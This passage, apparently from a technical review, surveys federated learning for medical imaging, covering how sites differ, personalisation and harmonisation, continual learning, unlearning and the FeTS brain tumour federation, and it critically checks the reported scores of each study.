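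The polyp results fit the rule better. Fine-tuning and FedBN beat most of the harmonisation methods, but a variant of MixStyle, which blends the brightness and contrast of different training images, matched FedBN at 0.80. Only Ditto and FedAdam beat separate training, and FedAdam scored 0.88. Shiranthika and Saeedi class FedAdam as personalisation, but it only changes how the server applies the averaged update, so all sites end up with the same model. Since one shared model did that well, the polyp sites can't have needed their own models.

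The rule also rests on one clear case of each kind of variation, and the two cases differ in much more than that. The tuberculosis task needs a single label per image while the polyp task needs an outline, and they used different networks. Nobody measured how much of the variation was in appearance. The tuberculosis sites also had uneven mixes of diagnoses, a third kind of difference that altering brightness cannot correct. Shiranthika and Saeedi acknowledge that their advice requires knowing in advance how sites differ, which hospitals normally don't know.

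A broader comparison, *FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 methods on nine outlining tasks, including polyps, prostate MRI and tissue slides from three makes of slide scanner. Personalised methods, particularly those with local batch normalisation, consistently beat methods that produce one shared model, though no method was best everywhere. The paper identifies Ditto as one of the methods that protect the sites with the worst scores.

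### Scores that cannot be taken at face value

Several of Shiranthika and Saeedi's test sets are tiny. Montgomery had 13 images, and in every other task except brain tumours, the smallest site had between 15 and 20. At Montgomery, AdaIN's score of 0.8434 corresponds to one error and Ditto's 0.6486 to two, so the apparent advantage of harmonisation there comes from one X-ray. The tables don't show how much the scores varied between training runs.

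Ditto had a Dice coefficient of 1.0000 at three of the four polyp sites, which together had 117 test images. A score that high would mean matching the reference outline almost pixel for pixel in every image, and networks seldom match even their training outlines that closely. Pooled training scored between 0.79 and 0.91 at the same sites. A scoring mistake is the most likely explanation, so Ditto's 0.97 for polyps should not count as evidence.

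Some classification scores also look wrong. CycleGAN's kappa of 0.8158 at Montgomery is impossible for a two-class task with 13 images. Fine-tuning's kappa of 0.8678 at TBX11K may be a copying mistake, because it is identical to fine-tuning's Dice score at the third polyp site and doesn't correspond to a whole number of errors on 160 evenly split images.

The pooled Dice of 0.9355 for FedAvg probably belongs to the skin-lesion task, where weighting the site scores by test images gives 0.934. It cannot be the polyp result, because the four polyp sites scored between 0.44 and 0.83, and an average over their images cannot exceed the highest site score. The same weighting gives about 0.75 for polyps. This average also hides a weak site, the smallest, where FedAvg scored 0.44 on 19 test images and separate training scored 0.78.

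The many zeros are also suspicious. FedBN scored 0 at all four tuberculosis sites, including the Pakistani one, where both FedAvg and separate training made a single error. FedAdam scored 0 at every site in all three classification tasks after doing very well at outlining, and SCAFFOLD scored 0 throughout two of them. Unsuitable training settings could cause these zeros. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Debunking Optimization Myths in Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification* that recent methods are often sensitive to each site's optimiser and learning rate. Fine-tuning's kappa of 0.03 at Shenzhen also suggests unsuitable settings, since a network trained there from the start reached 0.85. Shiranthika and Saeedi trained every method on the same schedule, which looks fair but penalises methods that need different settings.

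### A new hospital has no version of its own

Personalised models belong to the hospitals that trained them. When a hospital outside the group wants to use the result, what it lacks depends on the method:

- **FedBN.** The hospital has the shared layers but no normalisation layers. It can estimate μ and σ from its own unlabelled images, but γ and β come from training on labelled ones.
- **Ditto and fine-tuning.** The hospital can use the shared model, but that is the model whose failures made personalisation necessary.
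- **Methods with a local output layer**, such as FedPer. The hospital has no layer that turns the network's signals into a diagnosis.

A hospital that did not take part in the training could use a participant's version of the model, but that version suits the participant's scanner and patients. It could also average the answers of all the versions, or label some images and train a version itself. The score that each participant's model earned on its own patients is therefore weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

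Harmonisation leaves a single shared model, so a new hospital needs only a way to convert its images. It can use histogram matching once it has the reference. To use CycleGAN, it must train a new converter, and it needs expert readers to check whether conversion has added or removed signs of disease.

### CT at one hospital and MRI at another

The same organ looks very different on CT and on MRI. In *Federated Learning for Cross-Modality Medical Image Segmentation via Augmentation-Driven Generalization*, Nagaraju, Moradi and colleagues (2026) simulated two hospitals, one with only CT scans and the other with only MRI scans, and trained networks to outline five abdominal organs. The CT hospital had 510 to 704 training scans per organ and the MRI hospital had 65 to 84, so FedAvg gave the CT hospital about 89% of the weight. The 60 CT and 60 MRI test scans came from a separate collection.

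Nagaraju and colleagues did not try to make CT look like MRI. They scrambled the appearance of every training image, so that the network would have to rely on anatomy. Their method, called GIN, works as follows:

1. The site generates a small network of four layers with random weights, new for each batch of images.
2. It runs a scan through this network, which changes brightness and texture but leaves every organ where it was.
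3. It blends the result with the original in random proportions: x_mix = α · net(x) + (1 − α) · x, with α between 0 and 1.
4. It rescales the blend to the original's overall magnitude and trains on it with the original outline.

The table gives Dice scores averaged over the five organs.

| Training | Tested on MRI | Tested on CT |
|---|---|---|
| MRI hospital alone | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| CT hospital alone | 0.43 | 0.76 |
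| Pooled | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Pooled with GIN | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FedAvg | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| FedAvg, separate batch normalisation for CT and MRI | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| FedAvg with GIN | 0.77 | 0.80 |

With plain FedAvg, both hospitals did worse on their own type of scan than they would have training alone. With GIN, both did better and came close to pooled training. Separate batch normalisation, the idea behind FedBN, failed almost completely on MRI. Nagaraju and colleagues think that separate statistics conflict with averaging the remaining weights. The CT hospital's dominance in the average may have made this worse by fitting the shared layers to CT signals. Zhu and colleagues got good results with local batch normalisation in federations where all sites used the same type of scan.

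Hospitals that did worse alone gained more from joint training. In another test, a hospital with only 20 MRI scans trained jointly with a hospital that had 100 CT scans. The MRI hospital's Dice score rose from 0.073 to 0.437 for the pancreas but fell from 0.851 to 0.770 for the liver.

A heart-outlining test used CT and MRI centres that had taken no part in training. The training data came from two CT hospitals and one MRI hospital, with 20 scans each. On the unseen CT centre, models trained at a single CT hospital scored 0.952 and 0.965, FedAvg 0.870 and FedAvg with GIN 0.890. On the unseen MRI centre, the MRI hospital's own model scored 0.735, FedAvg 0.716 and FedAvg with GIN 0.796. The MRI hospital would therefore gain from joining if GIN were used, but a CT hospital would do better to train alone. Training with GIN on pooled data scored 0.963 on CT, so the CT hospitals' lower scores came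 from keeping the data at separate hospitals, not from having the network learn MRI as well. Nagaraju and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

### Large pretrained models

In *FM²*, Chen and Shu (2026) tested five sites, each with a different type of image: retinal photographs, blood cells, kidney cells, colon tissue and skin photographs. Networks that each site trained alone averaged 69.5% accuracy, while FedAvg scored 11.4% and FedBN 13.0%. The kidney site had 64% of all the images and the retinal site 0.4%, and the sites had no diagnoses in common. In *OmniFM*, Liu, Wang and Shan (2026) attribute such failures to an extreme form of client drift, in which the averaged model has a high loss at every site.

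Starting from a large model that already recognises many kinds of image should help, because the sites' copies then have less to learn and should drift apart less. Chen and Shu repeated the test with CLIP, a model pretrained on everyday pictures and their captions. The scores rose sharply, to 38.5% for FedAvg and 41.5% for FedBN, but both remain far below the 69.5% that the sites reached alone with a small network and no pretraining. Chen and Shu give no score for sites that fine-tune CLIP alone, which would probably be higher still, so it is unknown how much accuracy the sites still lose by training jointly.

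Chen and Shu's own method did better than separate training. It adds two groups of small modules to the network. One group has a module for each diagnosis and stays at the site. The other has a module for each type of image, and the server averages these. A penalty keeps the averaged modules close to the shared version. The largest variant scored 76.1% without pretraining and 83.6% with CLIP. For three new types of image, they combined the sites' personalised models and fine-tuned them on 5% of the new data, reaching between 91% and 98%. They do not report the score of a model trained on that 5% alone.

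Pretraining almost closed the gap in a task where sites have more in common. Chen and Shu also fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on medical images at three sites. Depending on which parts of the model the sites trained, FedAvg scored between 0.783 and 0.823 when the sites had similar mixes of scan types, and between 0.775 and 0.827 when they did not. For any one choice of parts, the two scores differed by at most 0.008. Questions and answers are in the same language whatever the scanner, so the data at these sites have much more in common than five sets of unrelated diagnoses do.

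Pretraining does not always prevent a loss of accuracy, however. The six skin clinics in Leclercq and colleagues' study also started from a pretrained network, and five of them still lost accuracy with FedAvg.

Large models also require sending a lot of data back and forth every round. *A Federated Learning-Friendly Approach for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of SAM in 3D Segmentation* reduces the amount for SAM, a large pretrained outlining model, by using low-rank adapters (LoRA). The hospitals freeze a table of weights W and train only a correction to it, the product of two narrow tables B and A. For a 768 × 768 table and a correction of width 8, each hospital sends 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, about 2%. Freezing W also prevents hospitals from overwriting the pretrained weights, though they can still overwrite one another's corrections.

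## Hospitals that join late or withdraw

In the studies so far, the same hospitals trained the model from the first round to the last, but in practice the group changes. A hospital may join when the model is already in use, buy a different scanner, start labelling a new disease, or leave and ask the others to remove what the model learned from its patients.

### Adding a scanner or a hospital to a finished model

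The simplest way to add a hospital is to train the finished model further on the new hospital's images. In *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021), Gupta, Singh and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density. They moved the model from one maker's mammography machine to another's and, in a separate test, from a collection covering 33 institutions to 8,603 images from Massachusetts General Hospital. Both times, the further training made the model significantly worse on the old images.

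Much of the damage came from batch normalisation, whose running estimates of the mean and variance shift towards the new images. Each batch updates the mean like this:

μ ← 0.9 μ + 0.1 μ_batch

The variance follows the same rule. Each batch replaces a tenth of the current estimate, so after 44 batches about 1% of the original remains. With batches of 32, that is about 1,400 images, less than a quarter of one epoch at Massachusetts General. The estimates change even if every weight stays fixed, so a penalty on weight changes, such as EWC, cannot prevent this.

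Suppose a signal inside the network averages 60 at the old hospital, with a standard deviation of 10, and 40 at the new one, with a standard deviation of 5. Normalizing a typical image from the old hospital with the old estimates gives (60 − 60) / 10 = 0. With the new estimates, the same image gives (60 − 40) / 5 = 4, and the old hospital's images spread over twice the range, so the later layers receive values they were never trained on.

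Gupta and colleagues derive how the new estimates change the spread of a layer's output on old images. With the old estimates, the output's variance is about γ², where γ is the layer's learned scale. With the new ones, it is γ² · Var(x) / σ²_new, which depends on the variance of the incoming signal x. They argue that the distortion therefore builds up from layer to layer, but their measurements only partly support this. From an early layer to a late one, the average variance rose from 0.03 to 0.97 with the new estimates and from 0.01 to 0.63 with the old ones. The variance was larger with the new estimates at both depths, but it grew by a smaller factor. The derivation also leaves out the shift in the mean, which is the larger error in the example above.

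Their remedy is to freeze the old estimates and use them for further training and for all later patients. Unlike FedBN, this keeps a single model for everyone. Freezing the estimates reduced the forgetting, and adding EWC reduced it further. The table gives weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises a model more for larger grading errors.

| Training | Old machine | New machine | Old institutions | New hospital |
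|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Old estimates, EWC at best strength | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Old estimates, very strong EWC | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the combination completely prevents forgetting, which is nearly true for the old institutions, but performance on the old machine ended 0.07 below pooled training. The best penalty strength was also 200 times greater in the hospital test than in the scanner test, so a group would have to search for it again each time it extended the model, using test images from both the old and new sources.

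### Joining while the others keep training

In parallel training, the earlier hospitals can keep training after a new one joins. Wagner, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of Federated Learning from Client Databases with Different Brain Diseases*, trained a U-Net to outline lesions in MRI databases, most of which covered different diseases. A new database joined after 300 rounds, and all sites then trained for 200 more.

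The earlier sites' Dice scores stayed stable, and rose slightly when the newcomer brought a disease that was new to the model. Newcomers with a disease the model had already trained on did better than they would have by training alone, and those with a new disease did about as well. When a newcomer had a type of MRI scan that no other site used, Wagner and colleagues added an input channel to the network and copied its starting weights from an existing channel. They needed no safeguard against forgetting, because every earlier site still trained on its own images in every round.

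They also compared three ways of normalising. The average Dice score at the participating sites was 69.1 out of 100 when each site kept its own batch normalisation, as in FedBN, and 62.9 when the server averaged those layers. Instance normalisation, which uses each scan's own mean and spread and so has no running estimates to lose, scored 66.0. At two databases outside the group, instance normalisation scored 64.0 and site-specific batch normalisation 60.0. A group that expects to share its model with newcomers might therefore choose instance normalisation, despite the lower score at its own sites.

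### New findings after the old images have gone

Hospitals cannot always reuse their old images, because they archive them or change how they label them. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) simulated this in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* with CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. They divided the patients among four sites in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The third site had more intensive-care patients, and the fourth had more follow-up examinations.

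No hospital joins late in this study. All four sites trained in every round, and the patients and diagnoses arrived in three stages of 40 rounds each:

1. The sites labelled six findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.
2. They added pneumonia and atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.
3. They added lung lesions and a widening of the space between the lungs.

At each stage, a site could train only on that stage's patients. To limit forgetting, Sinhal and colleagues combined elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with prototype rehearsal.

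For EWC, each site estimates how important each weight is for its own patients, adds noise to the estimates, and sends them to the server. The server averages them in proportion to each site's number of images and blends the result into a running record. All sites use this record in their penalty in the next stage, so a weight that is very important at one hospital becomes harder to change at all four.

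For prototype rehearsal, each site runs correctly classified X-rays through every layer except the last, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. It groups the features for each diagnosis into clusters and keeps up to 20 typical examples, the prototypes, along with the scores that the last layer gave them. In the next stage, the site adds this term to its loss:

(1 / |M|) Σ ‖f(z; w) − s‖²

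M is the site's set of prototypes, z is a prototype's features, s is its stored scores and f is the last layer with its current weights w. The term penalises changes in how the last layer scores old cases. It does not constrain the earlier layers, and if they change, an old patient's X-ray produces features that the prototypes no longer represent. Of the two methods, only EWC limits that change, which may be why they did better together than separately.

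The table gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage, averaged over findings. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the best score on each of the first two stages to the final score.

| Training | Score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with all stages' images available throughout | 86.8 | 1.2 |
| FedAvg, plain fine-tuning stage by stage | 80.4 | 9.7 |
| Each site alone, with EWC and prototypes | 83.1 | 4.9 |
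| FedAvg with EWC | 85.0 | 3.8 |
| FedAvg with prototypes | 84.3 | 4.1 |
| FedAvg with both | 86.2 | 2.0 |
| FedAvg with both, moderate privacy noise | 85.9 | 2.2 |
| FedAvg with both, strong privacy noise | 84.6 | 3.0 |

With both safeguards and moderate noise, the model forgot less than a quarter as much as with plain fine-tuning, and scored within a point of the model that could always use every image. The score rose most at the intensive-care site, from 78.6 to 84.5. On X-rays from a Boston hospital that took no part, it rose from 78.4 to 82.0.

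The abstract gives a gain of 2.8 to 4.1 points over both FedAvg and plain fine-tuning, but the tables show a gain of 5.5 points over fine-tuning and a loss of 0.9 against FedAvg with all the images. Sinhal and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs, or say outright whether the sites kept labelling the first six findings in later stages. If they did, the model continued to train on those findings, and it is surprising that fine-tuning lost nearly ten points.

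### What the privacy noise cost

The sites used differential privacy, with the same kind of cap and noise as in generative replay. Moderate noise lowered performance by 0.3 points and strong noise by 1.6, a small loss if the protection is good. But Sinhal and colleagues say only that ε was "in the single-digit range" and give no value for either noise level. Protection varies widely within that range, since one X-ray can make an outcome up to about 3 times as likely at an ε of 1 and about 8,000 times as likely at an ε of 9.

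The limit also applies to each X-ray separately, and CheXpert averages 3.4 X-rays per patient. For a patient with three X-rays, ε is three times as large.

The prototypes appear to leave another gap. They are computed from earlier patients' data without added noise, and although they stay at the hospital, they affect every training step in the next stage. The cap limits only the influence of images in the current batch, not an earlier patient's influence through a prototype.

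### Changing patients and a new disease

A hospital's patients, like its labels, change over time. In *FedMedICL* (2024), Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues combined three kinds of shift: uneven numbers of each diagnosis, patient groups that differ between hospitals, and changes in those groups over time. They split each of six image collections among 10 simulated hospitals, except the largest, which they split among 50. Over four periods, each hospital's mix of patients, usually by age, changed independently of the other hospitals.

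They ran several methods on top of FedAvg. The simplest, class balancing, fills each batch with equal numbers of images from every diagnosis, and group balancing does the same for patient groups. Among the more specialised methods, SWAD averages many versions of the weights collected during training, and CRT trains the network and then retrains its last layer on balanced data.

Class balancing did best on five of the six collections. Group balancing did best on the other, a collection of retinal photographs in which older and younger patients' images differed markedly in contrast. SWAD and CRT underperformed on all six, although both had done well in earlier benchmarks that tested one kind of shift at a time. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute this to the many steps SWAD needs to converge and to CRT's two stages, which are cumbersome when conditions keep changing.

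The comparison suits class balancing because the score weights every diagnosis equally, as class balancing does in training. Even so, class balancing scored about 50% on one collection, no better than guessing between the two possible answers.

Alhamoud and colleagues also simulated the arrival of COVID-19 at five hospitals. No hospital had a case in the first period. The share of patients with COVID-19 then rose to 10%, 50% and 90% at three hospitals. At the other two, it stayed at zero for another period before rising to 10% and 50%.

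Networks trained with class balancing learned to recognise COVID-19 quickly but forgot other conditions. Experience replay, which mixes stored old images into training, preserved performance on other conditions, but networks trained this way were slow to detect COVID-19. Networks that hospitals trained alone learned slowly and also forgot severely. The best method may therefore change as an outbreak goes on. However, the COVID-19 X-rays came from a different collection than the others, so a network could score well partly by recognising where an image came from.

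Later work also casts doubt on specialised methods. *Federated Learning for Medical Image Classification* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared recent federated algorithms on several medical collections. No algorithm was consistently best, and many may do worse on medical images than their results on everyday photographs suggest. The paper did not compare ways of filling batches, so it does not retest class balancing.

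### Dropping out for a while

Hospitals also drop out unintentionally, for example when software crashes or a network link fails. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026), in *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, simulated this with groups of four to eight participants, using everyday photographs, tabular data and solar-power readings instead of medical images. Training lasted 30 rounds. One participant took part in only two rounds, at the start, middle or end, or in four rounds, two at the start and two at the end.

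On the photographs, the model's score jumped whenever that participant took part. If the participant contributed only at the start, the model later forgot much of what it had learned. When the participant returned for the last two rounds, the model recovered part of the loss, and it recovered more if the participant had also been there at the start, but the score never reached that of uninterrupted training. In one of the tables, the absent participant held most of the data, mainly from one of the two classes, and its late return made the model worse.

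Stricker and colleagues also found that test scores were too high while a participant was away, because nobody tested the model on the data it now handled worst. The scores were most inflated when the absent participant held classes that no one else had. A group that picks its model version by the sites' combined score, as parallel training allows, could therefore pick a bad one while a hospital is offline.

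### Removing a hospital's influence

A hospital that leaves for good may also want its influence removed from the trained model. Chen and Shu (2026), in *Lethe*, point to the right to be forgotten in European data protection law, which may oblige a group to remove a hospital's or a patient's influence. Retraining from scratch without the relevant images removes it completely, but the group has to repeat the whole training. Unlearning methods try to reach a similar model with less computation.

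Chen and Shu tested twelve such methods. In the main experiments, they divided image collections among 20 simulated sites, trained a small network with FedAvg for 150 rounds, and then removed one site. The table shows percentage accuracy on the remaining sites' images after the removal, under mild label skew (α = 1) and strong label skew (α = 0.1).

| Method | Blood cells, mild | Blood cells, strong | Colon tissue, mild | Colon tissue, strong | Retinal scans, mild | Retinal scans, strong |
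|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 55.3 | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| FedEraser | 77.6 | 65.1 | 63.9 | 61.7 | 80.9 | 51.4 |
| FedRecovery | 72.0 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 57.1 | 79.1 | 49.5 |
| FedQUIT | 70.2 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 56.2 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| FedCARE | 71.4 | 56.3 | 62.7 | 21.5 | 79.0 | 38.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.1 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 33.6 | 33.0 |

Strong skew lowered accuracy at the remaining sites far more than the removal did. With strong skew, the model scored 64.2% on blood cells, 56.3% on colon tissue and 51.8% on retinal scans before the removal. Losing one site in 20 therefore lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 3.8 points, even with retraining. Chen and Shu give scores before removal only for strong skew, so it is not possible to tell from their figures whether a departure lowers accuracy more as skew grows.

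The choice of method became riskier as skew increased. FedCARE, which raises the loss on the departing site's images while trying to protect the others, matched retraining when skew was mild but collapsed on colon tissue when skew was strong. Plain gradient ascent, which raises that loss without the protection, ruined the model at every level of skew. A loss usually has no maximum, so ascent can keep pushing the shared weights away from values that every site needs. FedEraser, which replays stored updates from the original training, kept the highest accuracy but took about as long as retraining or longer. The other methods in the table were 15 to 39 times faster than retraining.

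Good accuracy at the remaining sites does not prove that a method removed anything. Across the classification tasks, the original model's weights were 0.35 away from the retrained model's. The gentler unlearning methods produced weights between 0.31 and 0.48 away, so most were no closer to the retrained model than the original was.

Chen and Shu also ran an attack that tries to tell whether an image was in the training data. Against FedRecovery, it scored between 0.64 and 0.80 on the tasks of outlining polyps and skin lesions, where guessing would score 0.5. Retraining without the departing site barely changed the Dice scores on these tasks, so an attack like this is needed to detect what remains of the site's images.

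Some departing hospitals had gained little from the shared model. With strong skew, the model's accuracy at the site that left the colon-tissue group was 5.4% before it left, below the 11% expected from guessing among the nine tissue types. A score this low means that the model was failing there, although Chen and Shu suggest that other sites already covered its diagnoses.

The hardest case is when the only hospital with images of a diagnosis withdraws. After retraining, the model still scored 67.4% on blood cells and 54.7% on colon tissue at the remaining sites. Those sites had no images of the lost diagnosis, so testing there cannot detect that the model no longer recognises it. Stricker and colleagues found the same problem during temporary absences. The hospitals would need test images from outside the group to measure the loss.

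Chen and Shu advise groups to judge in advance how hard it will be to remove a hospital's data, and to retrain fully only in hard cases. They base this judgment on the data skew between sites and whether the hospital is the only one supplying cases of a diagnosis. They also suggest building models with a small separate module for each site, so that the group could delete a hospital's module when it leaves. The shared part of the model would still contain whatever it had learned from that hospital.

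## A brain tumour model trained across 71 sites

In most of the studies so far, one research group held all the images and simulated the hospitals. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative instead trained a model across hospitals that kept their scans on their own machines. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports on 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. All had glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour that only about 3 in 100,000 people develop each year, so no single hospital sees many cases.

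The network outlined the same three regions that Manthe and colleagues scored: the dye-absorbing part, the tumour core and the whole tumour. Surgeons target the core, and radiotherapists need to know the tumour's full extent.

### How the federation trained

| Group | Sites | Patients | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public BraTS 2020 scans | 16 | 231 | Trained the starting model, then joined the federation as one participant |
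| Hospitals in the federation | 49 | 5,493 | Trained and validated the shared model |
| Held-out sites | 6 | 590 | Testing only |

Six of the 71 sites did not train the model. The other 65 held out a fifth of their patients for validation, so the model was trained on scans from about 4,600 patients.

Pati and colleagues first trained a starting model on 185 of the public patients, because a network that starts from trained weights converges faster. They left out public scans from hospitals that would later join the federation, to avoid counting any patient twice. During federated training, they included the public scans as an extra participant so that the model would not forget them.

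In each round, every site trained for one epoch, and a server at the University of Pennsylvania combined their copies of the model with FedAvg. Each epoch used only one random block of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per patient, which probably limited client drift. Pati and colleagues stopped after 73 rounds, having seen no meaningful change since round 42.

They also reduced the differences between sites before training. The scanners came from five makers and had magnetic fields of 1 to 3 tesla. Every site ran the same software, which aligned each scan to a standard brain, resampled it to one-millimetre voxels and removed the skull and face. The software also used networks trained on BraTS data to draft tumour outlines for local experts to correct. This saved work and made the labels more uniform, but it may also have biased the experts towards the networks' outlines.

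### Gains over the starting model

Pati and colleagues give the gains as percentages. The fourth column of the table applies them to the starting scores.

| Region | Starting model, Dice | Gain at participating sites | Implied final Dice | Gain at held-out sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye-absorbing part | 0.63 | 27% | 0.80 | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 0.82 | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 0.87 | 16% |

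The gains must be relative. If they were percentage points, the tumour core would score 0.95 and the whole tumour 0.91, even though the core is smaller and the study's curves show higher scores for larger regions. The abstract also reports a 23% gain for the whole tumour, while the results section reports 16%.

The two harder regions improved most at the participating sites. At the held-out sites, the gain for the dye-absorbing part of the tumour was about half as large. Either the model fitted its training hospitals better, or the starting model had less room to improve at the held-out ones.

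The held-out test may somewhat overestimate how well the model would perform at a new hospital. The six sites were held out because they expected to join late, and 362 of their patients came from a clinical trial whose scans the researchers had screened by eye for image quality. Pati and colleagues also compared ten candidate versions of the final model on some of the held-out patients, which makes the test less independent, although the candidates differed little.

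### The missing pooled model

The 55 hospitals could not send their scans to one place, so nobody trained a pooled model. The final model beat the starting model, but it trained on about 25 times as many patients. This shows that more data helps, but not how much accuracy the sites lost by keeping their scans separate. Pati and colleagues rely on earlier work for that, including the ten-hospital experiments, where parallel training came within 0.01 of pooled training. Whether the gap stays that small across 49 hospitals is unknown.

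The study also reports averages over patients, the kind of score that did not reveal two failing sites in the tuberculosis study. Pati and colleagues do not compare the shared model with the models that each of the 49 hospitals could have trained alone.

Of the alternatives, an ensemble came closest to the shared model's performance. The four largest sites, each with more than 200 patients for training, continued training the starting model on their own scans, and the researchers averaged the four models' outputs. This used about a third of the federation's data and required only one exchange of models. On 154 held-out patients, the ensemble did not differ significantly from the shared model in any region, though the whole-tumour difference was close to significant (p = 0.06).

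Pati and colleagues conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaboration. The comparison only weakly supports this, because an ensemble of four hospitals' models is itself a collaboration. It also suggests that much of the gain was available with far less coordination. However, a clinic would have to run four models on every patient instead of one, and all four had started from weights trained on scans from 16 other sites.

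Adding hospitals also eventually stopped helping. A preliminary federation with 2,471 patients had already improved greatly on the starting model. The full federation had more than twice as many patients but did not score significantly higher on the held-out patients. By then the model's outlines differed from the experts' by no more than experts' outlines differ from each other, so the labels may have been too inconsistent to show further improvement.

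### A hospital with wrong outlines

Pati and colleagues watched the shared model's validation scores during training and fixed label problems serious enough to lower them. They found subtler label problems only after training, by looking for sites where the finished model scored badly. At Site 48, scores were unstable and far below average throughout training, and a small sample of its scans turned out to have wrong outlines.

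The shared model kept improving, and the paper describes federated learning as robust to such problems. But Site 48 had only 46 patients, so FedAvg gave it less than 1% of the weight. Pati and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much better the model would have been without the faulty data, and recommend automatic alerts when a site's scores are unusually low.

### A competition between averaging methods

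The FeTS organisers also ran a competition, whose first task was to improve on FedAvg. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports mainly on the 2022 edition. Training was simulated using public data from 1,251 patients at 23 sites, with simulated timings based on measurements from the real federation. Every team used the same U-Net and had one simulated week to train it. Teams could change how the server combined the copies of the model, which sites trained in each round, the learning rate and the number of local epochs. The organisers then retrained every entry with the data divided into 29 sites, a division the teams had not seen.

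The score in the table is an average rank, so lower is better. Convergence speed made up a third of the score, and the accuracy of the outlines made up the rest.

| Team | Sites training in each round | What set a site's weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLSTAR | Six largest | Size × validation loss | 2.75 |
| Sanctuary | All, alternating with fast sites only | Size × closeness to the average model × room to improve | 3.05 |
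| RoFL | All | Size × closeness to the average model | 3.35 |
| gauravsingh | Six at random | Size + recent improvement | 3.67 |
| rigg | Some large sites dropped at random | Size + recent improvement + recent loss | 4.65 |
| HT-TUAS | Four at random | Size + closeness to the average model | 4.69 |
| Flair | All | Steps chosen to harm no site | 5.85 |

Six of the seven teams kept FedAvg's weighting by size and combined it with something else. The winning rule multiplies each site's FedAvg weight by its share of the total validation loss, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one site has 300 patients and a validation loss of 0.2, and another has 100 patients and a loss of 0.4. FedAvg gives them 75% and 25% of the weight, and their shares of the total loss are one third and two thirds. The products are 0.25 and 0.167, which rescale to 60% and 40%. The small site gets more weight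 than under FedAvg because the model has more room to improve there.

The same rule would also raise the weight of a site with wrong labels, such as Site 48.

Zenk and colleagues conclude that adaptive weights and leaving out some sites can improve both speed and accuracy. The ranking can't separate the two effects, because entries differed in several ways at once, and no single method stood out in the teams' own experiments. Leaving sites out is also an odd solution for a group of real hospitals. The winning model never trained on scans from the smaller sites, and because the ranking was based on individual patients, it doesn't show how the model performed at the sites left out.

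In the 2021 edition, one team passed the model from site to site. Its results were consistently worse than those of the FedAvg-based methods.

*The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) describes a later edition, which again compared averaging methods. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that six teams took part and that the best reached mean Dice scores of 0.73 for the dye-absorbing part, 0.76 for the core and 0.75 for the whole tumour.

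### Forty-one models sent to 32 institutions

The competition's second task kept the patients' scans in place and moved the finished models. Teams could train on pooled public data, so this was a test of how models travel, and not of federated training. The organisers evaluated five new entries and 36 models from the BraTS 2021 competition in these steps:

1. Each team packed its model and everything needed to run it into a container, a self-contained software package.
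2. The organisers ran the container on a few training scans and checked its memory use and running time.
3. They sent it to the institutions through MedPerf, a testing platform that *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* introduces.
4. Each institution ran the models on its own patients and returned the scores.

The test covered 2,625 patients from 32 institutions, over four times as many patients as the BraTS 2021 test set. Of these institutions, 24 had not contributed to that set. The best model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with about 0.83 for agreement between experts.

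But the models did noticeably worse at several institutions, mostly on the tumour core and the dye-absorbing part. The best models scored about the same within an institution, while their scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital would therefore have gained little by choosing the top model over the other leading ones, and all of them might still have done worse there. Zenk and colleagues call the drops in mean score moderate, but some patients' tumours were outlined very poorly even at institutions with good median scores.

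Some of these failures occurred even at institutions that had supplied training scans. In the worst cases, the organisers found that models marked bright areas caused by other diseases as tumour swelling, missed small dye-absorbing spots separate from the main tumour, and marked the extent of dead tissue unreliably. Only one of the five new entries tried to adapt to unfamiliar hospitals, by recalculating its batch normalisation statistics for each test scan. It ranked ninth of 41, and the top six were all models from 2021.

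The reference outlines had faults too. One organiser checked the scans that 16 institutions could share, from 1,201 test patients, and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. In 43 patients, annotators had mistaken blood for dye-absorbing tumour. Excluding the faulty cases did not change the results significantly, possibly because the training labels contained the same mistakes.

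A good model can help find such errors. When the organisers sorted the patients by how well a leading model agreed with the reference, the fifth with the lowest agreement contained 54% of the major errors. More than a quarter of the patients in that fifth had a faulty outline, so checking them first would save a lot of time. Each hospital could run this check on its own patients without sharing the scans.

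### Six German hospitals and the simpler alternatives

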